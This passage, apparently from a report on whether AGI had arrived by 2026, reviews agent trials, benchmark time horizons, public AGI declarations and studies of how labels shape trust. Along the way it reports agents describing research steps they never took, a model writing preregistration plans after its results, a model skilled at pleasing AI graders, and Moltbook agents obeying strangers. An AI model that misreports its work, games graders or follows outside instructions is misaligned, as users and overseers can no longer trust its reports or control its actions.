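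Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. Fable estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and thought it was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

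The paper was also 182 pages long. Mollick had told Fable to have other agents criticize the work, and it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some after it had results. No human has fully checked the findings.

In another trial, Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes.

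Mollick called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because even under his limited definition it fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He thinks these gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Like the reviews of Muse and Dots, his trials can't show how common the gaps are. "Jagged AGI" is close to "proto-AGI" in the degree sense, but it is more informative because it suggests that the missing abilities are spread through tasks the AI can otherwise do well.

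Fable's reaction to criticism seems to extend beyond one trial. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had found many of the same problems when reviewing their own work, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that wouldn't explain why the agents ignored the length limit.

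### Do benchmarks overstate ability?

Naam argues from records like OpenAI's that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's time horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam says this gap is growing and attributes it to the selection of tidy tasks that a program can score.

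Some of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for people who have the right skills but don't know the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows it could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about 3 and 4. The remaining gaps are probably larger, because ten is the top of the range.

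The criteria for success also differ. METR's models work alone until a program scores the result. A researcher at OpenAI can step in as soon as an agent seems to be going wrong, so an agent that would have recovered may not get credit for finishing alone. This would make OpenAI's rates too low, though a classifier that counts some failures as successes would make them too high.

Differences in harness probably don't explain the gap. The agents OpenAI's researchers use have access to the company's own tools, so they should do at least as well as they would in METR's general-purpose harness. But some of the sessions may have used weaker models than those in the benchmark estimates.

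Naam's point about slow growth depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. We can see this by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 170 and 340 minutes long. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 for a doubling in length. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.55 above the figure for the shorter tasks. Reaching 80% therefore requires halving 170 minutes about 3.4 times (1.55 / 0.46), to about 16 minutes.

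| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

This is a rough extrapolation from two rates a month, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since these figures include no adjustment. But the rows differ greatly. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast, though slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its new tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, the same pattern METR's own figures showed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

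Epoch's results support Naam on a different point. He relies on a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on Epoch's general capabilities index into a time horizon. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on that index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models with similar general scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean someone can hand an agent nine hours of ordinary work. But his comparison doesn't show that the benchmark trend is an illusion. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge agents' work on real freelance projects, also rose, from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months.

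### When the user can't check the work

The activities that agents at OpenAI succeed at most often include monitoring, answering questions and communication. These are closer to an assistant's job than writing code to run models is, which is encouraging for Nadia's agent. But an AI researcher who asks an agent to watch a training run knows what a healthy run looks like and can often tell when the agent's report is wrong. Nadia may have handed over a job because she doesn't know how to do it herself, which would make the agent's mistakes harder for her to notice.

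Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 jobs correctly, reports failure on 5, and mistakenly reports success on the other 15. An expert who catches 12 of these mistakes accepts 83 results, of which about 4% are bad. A user who catches only 3 accepts 92 results, of which 13% are bad. The agent is equally capable for both, but the user can rely on it much less than the expert can.

The mistakes also become harder to spot as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and other files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only became clear when several sources were combined. The best model of June 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks. Newer models should do better,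 but a personal agent has to work with similarly scattered information, such as the message about Nadia's car that contained her new budget.

An agent's own account of its work may not be a reliable record. Inc. Russia reports on a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a check for research integrity, mostly because the models described steps they hadn't taken. The count is rough because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the systems tested, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Astra passed 11 of its own 15 papers. Running for longer didn't help. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours.

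A model can also do excellent work on the wrong problem. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is a reason to be careful about having one agent check another.

Many errands are easy to check. If the agent books the wrong dates in Lisbon, Nadia can see this in the hotel's confirmation. She would find it much harder to tell whether the agent has recommended the right health insurance or left an important clause out of its summary of a lease. Persistent memory could help with the mistakes she notices, because the agent can save her correction and apply it next time. But if she accepts bad insurance advice, the agent may save its method as one that worked.

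## Who says AGI has arrived, and on what grounds

Several prominent people and companies said during 2026 that AGI had arrived, and others said that it clearly hadn't. If a speaker gives a definition and evidence, anyone can check whether the evidence meets the definition, and the speaker's motives hardly matter. Without either, we have only the speaker's judgment to go on, so it matters a good deal whether they have something to sell. A remark that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight.

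### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that OpenAI and many other companies use to train and run their models. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could do his job. Keegan's *Jensen Huang* quotes Fridman's description of that job, which was to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". Fridman specified a company worth $1 billion and suggested five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

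Huang then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but not forever. In the interview excerpts that Glenn Lockwood posted, Huang imagines an agent making a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before the business folds. He adds that many internet-boom companies had websites no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could already produce.

Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion. But getting that many people to pay for an app is much harder than making one, and Huang named no agent that had done so. Even when Claude Fable 5.2 planned Ethan Mollick's far smaller business months later, it estimated its chance of success at less than 50%.

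Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang later put the odds of 100,000 OpenClaw agents building Nvidia at zero percent in the same podcast. Nvidia profits when people run more agents, so this remark went against his interest. It is probably a better guide to what he thinks of OpenClaw than the headline.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he meant a model rather than an agent. His post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 coming next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition. It also reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Texas.

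Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* mentions an older definition from Huang and Nvidia, under which an AI must earn top scores on professional and standardized tests. Passing exams is quite different from running a billion-dollar company, so it is unclear which standard Huang thought Astra had met. According to TechSpot (2026), both declarations sounded like attempts to sell chips.

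Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he used the same kind of argument against other people that week. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he told an investment conference there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. If a commercial motive is a reason to discount warnings about AI, it is also a reason to discount an announcement of AGI from the company that supplied the chips.

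### Greg Brockman and "the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has expressed varying degrees of confidence that AGI has arrived. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, and gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing.

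He was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about opinion, so it could come true because models improve or because people lower their thresholds.

Besides benchmark scores, Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to use a computer. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been thinking about computer use since 2015 and thinks it could mark the start of the AGI era. Until recently, programmers had to write a connector for each piece of software they wanted an AI to use, and some software couldn't be connected at all. A model that works with a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle operate any of it. That is a good argument for breadth, but a model that can operate accounting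 software can't necessarily do accounting. Astra also failed many of the computer tasks in OpenAI's own tests.

Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that where memory is stored, in the model's weights or in a scratchpad, is a detail as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He was surprised at how far scratchpads had taken OpenAI's systems. On this view, a personal agent's notes count toward AGI if they help the agent learn and adapt.

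OpenAI also gains from the claim. Information Age reports that the company is worth more than $852 billion and is preparing to go public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, replied that AGI isn't so meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

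The term AGI once mattered in contracts, too. According to Kahn, Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI covered OpenAI's models up to but not including AGI, and a 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Stratechery's interviewer thought AGI no longer had a role in the agreement.

Brockman's September remarks were about Astra and came weeks before OpenAI launched Dots. The description of an April interview with Altman and Brockman on the Core Memory podcast came closer to calling personal agents AGI. It mentions a "personal AGI" that knows the user's calendar and taste and buys a concert ticket without asking. Buying the ticket would require memory, initiative and a way to pay, but hardly general intelligence.

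### An investor and a research firm

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote in early 2026 that long-horizon agents, which can work on a task for a long time, are "functionally AGI". It defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, which it broke down into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Training supplies the knowledge, extra computing while the model answers supplies the reasoning, and running the agent in a loop supplies the iteration. Sequoia thought coding agents had become good enough at iteration only in the preceding weeks.

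Its main illustration is an agent trying to recruit someone to promote a startup's product to developers. The agent finds job titles of little use, so it looks for people who give popular conference talks. It then checks their Twitter accounts, looks for signs that they might want to leave their jobs, and drafts an email to one woman, all in 31 minutes. The example explains the definition well but doesn't test it, because the essay gives no success rate and the story ends before anybody learns whether the woman wants the job.

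Sequoia admits that agents invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes confidently do exactly the wrong thing. It also says that it is an investor and has no authority to propose a technical definition of AGI. It has an obvious business reason to publish the essay, in which it urges founders to build businesses around agents.

Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, declared in September that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* compares Astra with criteria the firm had published 13 months earlier. This comparison is more rigorous than Huang's post because Forrester couldn't adjust the criteria to suit Astra. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools, and expected AGI to arrive in four stages.

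Forrester gives Astra clear credit for building tools, because it wrote its own code libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra barely passes on learning, since what it learns "dies with the run". Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Forrester says current models can ask questions to clarify a goal, but don't adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context a colleague would have.

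The definition requires action across domains, but a stage-one system only has to be effective "within a specific domain" under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage of AGI without being general. Forrester also expected stage-one systems to carry out related tasks over several days, but offers no evidence that Astra can do this.

Personal agents are supposed to add something close to what Forrester finds missing. A Dot that adapted to its owner over months would score better on collaboration than Astra alone, but the reviews so far are too short to show this.

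### "Minimum viable AGI"

*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI has arrived. Its author, Gordon, has no product to sell. He listed four requirements he would have set for AGI in 2018: novel reasoning, original plans, the ability to achieve goals (including ones the system sets itself), and enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought it was hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 met the first three.

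Gordon considered the fourth debatable, because the models couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich. He attributed this mostly to their harnesses, and thought they could probably do it with a few weeks' work and some progress in robotics. He conceded that they lacked the continual learning and full range of senses that people usually associate with AGI. So he called them "minimum viable AGI", after "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

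Gordon's evidence was mostly his own experience of writing code with the models, and he told a critic that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument. He was frightened by the pace of progress and hoped that declaring AGI would lead people to act, for instance by coordinating a pause in AI development. Sequoia also has a reason to declare AGI early, because it wants founders to be excited.

### The tests that critics propose

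The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded to Huang and Brockman on 10 September. It found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (making coffee in a stranger's kitchen), and Nils Nilsson's employment test (doing the jobs people are paid to do).

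The society found evidence that Astra is strong in several areas, but Astra had no direct results on other proposed tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, the society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models. The comparison shows that Huang's claim went well beyond the published results, but not that Astra falls short of AGI, since it may have abilities that haven't been tested. The society is an organization of AGI researchers, so it has an interest in having their tests decide the matter.

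Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had already agreed to a test of generality in a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was more optimistic about AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two men agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

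The tasks come in three levels of difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **The most accomplished people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

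A system that could do everything on the first two levels would score six and fail. To reach eight, it would need to do at least two tasks from the hardest level, which most people with general intelligence couldn't do. Forrester therefore has a point when it complains that some of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion (gleem), includes the objection that nobody uses such tasks to measure human intelligence. Passing would be impressive, but failing wouldn't rule out AGI, so the bet is better as a sufficient test than a necessary one.

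In his first reaction to Astra, reproduced in the same discussion, Marcus called it impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. AI may be close to succeeding at some of them. Astra has nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3, though the bet covers almost any video game. It has also converted at least one major proof into checkable form, though the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

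Marcus has his own stake in whether AGI has arrived. He founded an AI company, has written several books on AI, and has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. If language models reached AGI without these, he would have been wrong about a central question in his career. His praise of Astra is therefore better evidence than his doubts.

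Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had replied to an essay in Nature that argued AI already had human-level intelligence. Their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the right behavior can come from the wrong process. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even new photographs, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. In a study that compared people and language models as judges of news sources, the two groups often reached the same verdict, but the models gave confident answers where the evidence was thin, while people tended to hold back.

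This is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar and uncertain cases, but not quite a reason to give up on behavior as evidence, because unwarranted confidence is itself behavior, and the study detected it. The reply is also partly out of date. It plays down AI's mathematical successes as recombinations of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but AI has since solved far more famous ones.

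Walsh told Information Age he was confident that somebody would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but that would show Astra isn't AGI only if AGI must match every human ability. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in the same article that no definition is stable enough for anyone to show that Astra is AGI, which would also mean that nobody can show it isn't.

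Only one of these critics addressed personal agents directly. *Agents Unleashed*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the excitement over OpenClaw and Moltbook in early 2026. It judged that agents were "not there yet, or anywhere close" to AGI, pointing to security flaws, runaway costs, and Moltbook posts that differed little from what language models had written for years. It gave no definition of AGI, so this verdict is also testimony. It also concerns the agents of ten months ago. DeepLearning.AI teaches people about AI and so benefits from interest in agents, and the article did call them potentially "immensely useful".

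### From breadth and autonomy to an early AGI

Sequoia, Gordon and Forrester use different definitions, but their reasoning has much the same form:

1. Current models can make a meaningful attempt at most of the mental work that people do.
2. In a suitable harness, they can pursue a goal for hours, correct mistakes and decide what to do next.
3. Anything with this much breadth and autonomy is an early form of AGI, even if it is unreliable and lacks some human abilities.
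4. Therefore, models in such harnesses, including many personal agents, are early forms of AGI.

Some people think breadth is enough for a system to count as AGI. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who argues that "general" is the key word in AGI and that language models are general in a way that earlier, single-purpose AI systems were not. Kahn recalls that in 2023 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, in a paper that critics accused of hype. On the researchers' view, early AGI came before personal agents did.

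One commenter on Gordon's post disputes the models' breadth, saying that Gordon uses them mainly for coding and that they are much less competent at other tasks. Gordon's appeal to better harnesses is convincing for the sandwich, since Claude has no hands, but less convincing for the birthday party that Muse couldn't organize, which required judgment more than physical ability. The word "attempt" also makes the premise easy to satisfy, because a model can attempt almost anything described to it.

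Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the claim of autonomy, saying that language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. A supporter could fairly reply that, in principle, the harness supplies what the model lacks, since a file can store a goal and a timer can prompt the model to return to it every half hour. But the Bau Lab's OpenClaw agents had both and very rarely used them to continue their own work.

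The deepest disagreement is over whether breadth and autonomy are enough for AGI. Another commenter on Gordon's post argues that AGI means the opposite of narrow AI, so an AI that can't do every computer task a typical person can is still narrow, however useful it is. Someone else borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers on a misty mountain, who can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, though this doesn't matter much as long as they rope themselves together in time.

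The strict view seems too strict, because most people also fail at some things a typical person can do. But the lenient view makes the conclusion less interesting than it sounds. If "early AGI" just means a broad and somewhat autonomous system, the argument only renames what its premises describe. If it means a system with most of what AGI requires, proponents have to show that breadth and autonomy make up most of those requirements, even though they leave out continual learning and reliability, which are not obviously minor.

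### From steady progress to an ancestor

The other common argument supports the descent sense of "proto-AGI":

1. AI systems have steadily become able to do longer and harder tasks.
2. This progress will continue until some system is AGI.
3. That system will come from improving today's agents, not from a different kind of design.
4. Therefore, today's agents are ancestors of AGI.

Sequoia relies on progress in how long agents can work reliably. It put that time at about 30 minutes, assumed it would double every seven months, and projected day-long tasks by 2028 and century-long tasks by 2037. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months. METR has since found faster growth on well-specified tasks, which supports Sequoia's case. But tasks that would take a person a century are far beyond anything METR has measured, so the 2037 date is little more than an extrapolation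 from the assumed doubling rate.

In May, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that the coming year of agents was "a little bit like a practice run". He meant practice for society, which has to learn to cope with much more powerful systems. Agents can serve as that practice without being an early form of AGI, so his remark doesn't show that they are one. Neither does Marcus's description of language models as a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), show that AGI will develop from them.

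Hassabis does accept much of the argument. He is increasingly confident that the industry has found the right technical path, and he thinks agents already speed up AI research by making engineers more productive. He also had reasons to speak strongly. Google had just announced Gemini Spark, and he told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words to get governments and economists to prepare.

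Brockman is even more certain about how AGI will be reached. In an April interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said it was settled that text models would go all the way to AGI. Marcus disagrees because he thinks AGI needs explicit models of the world. He says Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of the kind he has long called for, and he feels vindicated. OpenAI could answer that it got those models by developing a language model. If both are right, AGI does need explicit world models, but developing language models can produce them.

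Continual learning is the other main reason to expect a different design. A commenter on Gordon's post calls it an architectural problem that making models larger won't solve, so a solution could take six months or six years. Another commenter suspects that notes and skill files are already a weak form of continual learning, but just good enough. Brockman would presumably agree with the second commenter, since he considers where memory is stored a detail.

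Steady progress in AI can't by itself settle whether today's agents are proto-AGI, because progress could continue all the way to AGI even if these agents are a dead end. Artificial light became steadily cheaper as people moved from candles to gas lamps to electric bulbs, but the bulb isn't a modified candle. Brockman told Stratechery that AI progress similarly looks exponential from a distance but consists of paradigm shifts up close.

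Even if the models in personal agents are ancestors of AGI, the harnesses may not be. Brockman said that several of the skill files OpenAI had painstakingly written for its models now make Astra perform worse, and he compared such scaffolding to training wheels. If later models do better without OpenClaw's instructions, checklists and memory files, developers will discard them. Some parts of a harness may last longer, since compaction and preserved reasoning greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But an agent that sorts email is an ancestor of AGI only if developers build AGI by changing that agent, and neither Hassabis nor Brockman has said that they will.

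### A proof by one model and errands by another

In the week after Astra's release, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. This made the talk of AGI seem more plausible, but the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check.

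The mistake to avoid is one of logical order. Let H(s, a) mean that system s has ability a. Then

∀a ∃s H(s, a)

means that for every ability, some system has it. An AGI requires something stronger:

∃s ∀a H(s, a)

This means one system has every ability on the list. If an internal model can prove theorems, Astra with a special harness can master unfamiliar games, and a Dot can sort an inbox, then all three abilities exist, but the Dot may not be able to prove theorems and the internal model may not be able to manage a calendar.

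Sequoia makes this mistake in its list of agents that people can already "hire". The list includes agents for medicine, law, recruiting, mathematics and chip design, among others, nearly all from different companies. Because these agents are specialists, the list is good evidence that AI is useful in many fields but weak evidence that any one of them is general.

The internal model's proof is relevant to the argument from steady progress because it shows what OpenAI can build, and companies often later release models as strong as their internal ones. A future Dot may well run on a model that good at mathematics, but that would not be new evidence about whether Dot can remember which of two budgets is current.

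If a personal agent could call a theorem prover, a legal specialist and a game player as tools, it would be fair to credit them all as a single system, much as Bill Nguyen's assistant gets credit for the several companies' models it runs. But the agent has to recognize what each job needs and choose the right specialist by itself, because if Nadia has to choose, she is supplying some of the generality.

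Marcus and Brundage's bet rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. That limit is reasonable for testing whether AI can write a prize-winning novel, but a personal agent has to handle each new errand for a few dollars, with no engineer to prepare it.

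## How the label affects expectations and the sense of risk

Calling an agent "proto-AGI" might affect whether users give it their credit card details, what they worry about afterwards, and whether they believe the next announcement about AI, even though the label doesn't change whether the agent books the right hotel. Researchers could test for these effects by describing the same system to different people under different names.

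### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no further description, and rated what it brought to mind on scales from 1 to 5.

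People thought AI was more capable than a statistical model (4.01 against 3.44), but no more capable than a computer program (4.10). They also thought AI was more humanlike than a computer program (2.39 against 1.76), meaning that it had things like intentions, beliefs and free will. AI's score was still below the midpoint of 3, so the average participant didn't think it had a mind. The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in capability ratings and 14% in humanlikeness ratings.

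The same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their answers. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, a system assigns Chris a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story gave the decision to a human manager or to a system with one of six names, and readers rated their trust from 1 to 7. These are the results for the manager and four of the names:

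| Who or what decides | Trust in assigning work | Trust in evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people trusted it 1.19 points less if it was called "artificial intelligence" than if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". That is about one standard deviation, a large effect for changing a couple of words. When the system only gave him a job to do, people trusted it slightly more if it was called AI. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in AI was about 2.5 points lower for evaluating Chris than for giving him a job to do.

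The best-known evidence about product names comes from cars. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five driving-assistance systems, all of which require the driver's constant attention. Teoh works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Each driver heard two of the five names, without the make of car or any explanation (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

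The drivers' beliefs didn't match how the systems worked. Fewer people thought they could take their hands off the wheel with Cadillac's Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Autopilot warned drivers who did so and Super Cruise didn't. Super Cruise instead used a camera to check that the driver was looking at the road.

The name may not be the only cause of drivers' misconceptions, since some had probably heard of Autopilot from Tesla's publicity. The survey also measured beliefs rather than driving. IIHS mentions fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car hadn't detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but nobody can say whether a different name would have prevented them. Drivers misunderstand other terms too. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated how much of the driving each of 13 common terms left to the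 car, and in several cases their answers didn't match the technical definition.

### Would people trust a "proto-AGI" too much?

None of these experiments used the term "proto-AGI", so any conclusion about its effects is indirect. The experiments by Langer and colleagues also predate ChatGPT, and people probably associate "AI" with different things now.

The two sets of results seem to conflict. The impressive name "Autopilot" made drivers too confident, but people were less willing to trust an evaluation of Chris when it was said to come from "artificial intelligence" than from a "statistical model". One possible explanation is that "Autopilot" describes what the driver can stop doing, while "artificial intelligence" describes a kind of system that people may not want to be judged by, even if they think it is very clever.

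"Proto-AGI" is the second kind of name. It might lead Nadia to expect a lot from her agent without making her comfortable leaving decisions to it. OpenAI's description of Dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" is more like "Autopilot", because it suggests the owner can stop handling things. If this explanation is right, the advertising is more likely than "proto-AGI" to make people careless.

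Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same agent and errands, telling different groups that it is an "assistant", an "agent" or a "proto-AGI", and recording which permissions people grant and how many drafts they read before sending. They would need about 165 people for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 48% against 33%. Continuing the study for several weeks would cost more but be worthwhile, because one wrong hotel booking may influence an owner more than any name.

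### What people tell pollsters

Polls show what Americans think of AI in general. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens, "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to. . . ?", followed by four endings:

| | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% |
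| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |

In July, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 people to compare AI with humans. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better and 28% thought it was worse. On factual questions, 44% thought it was better and 18% thought it was worse. The two polls had different respondents and questions, but together their results resemble those of the experiment with Chris, because quite a few Americans think AI reasons better than people do and fewer would trust it with an ethical decision.

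None of these questions mentions AGI, so the answers don't show how many people think it exists or is near. Answers to a question that did mention it would be hard to interpret. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Scientific American that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence, or are wondering whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. One person who answers "yes, AGI is here" could mean that chatbots can discuss any subject, while another could mean that a machine has become conscious. A pollster would learn more by asking whether any AI can now do a particular job without help.

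It is also hard to tell from these polls whether believing in AI's abilities makes people worry. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in August, only 32% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be "very positive" or "somewhat positive", and 16% chose neither positive nor negative. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and that more people were concerned than excited. But the people surprised by AI's pace may not be the ones who were concerned. If 55% of a sample gave each of two answers, anywhere from 10% to 55% of the sample could have given both.

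In the July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans at all three kinds of question YouGov asked about. Using AI may have raised their opinion of it, or they may use it a lot because they already thought highly of it.

### Moltbook and the wrong danger

A label can also make people worry about the wrong thing. When AI agents on the forum Moltbook announced a religion and declared humanity obsolete, Elon Musk wrote on X that these were the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the forum to AI takeoffs in science fiction.

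The dangers that researchers could document, such as exposed passwords and agents that obeyed strangers, were more ordinary. Owners who had connected an agent to their email that week needed to change some passwords and restrict what the agent could do, but believing they were witnessing the singularity gave them no particular reason to do either.

Karpathy soon made a more careful argument. He called the forum a dumpster fire and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers, but maintained that nobody had seen so many agents connected to one another before. This was much more useful than the comparison with science fiction, because owners could act on his advice and researchers could observe the network of agents.

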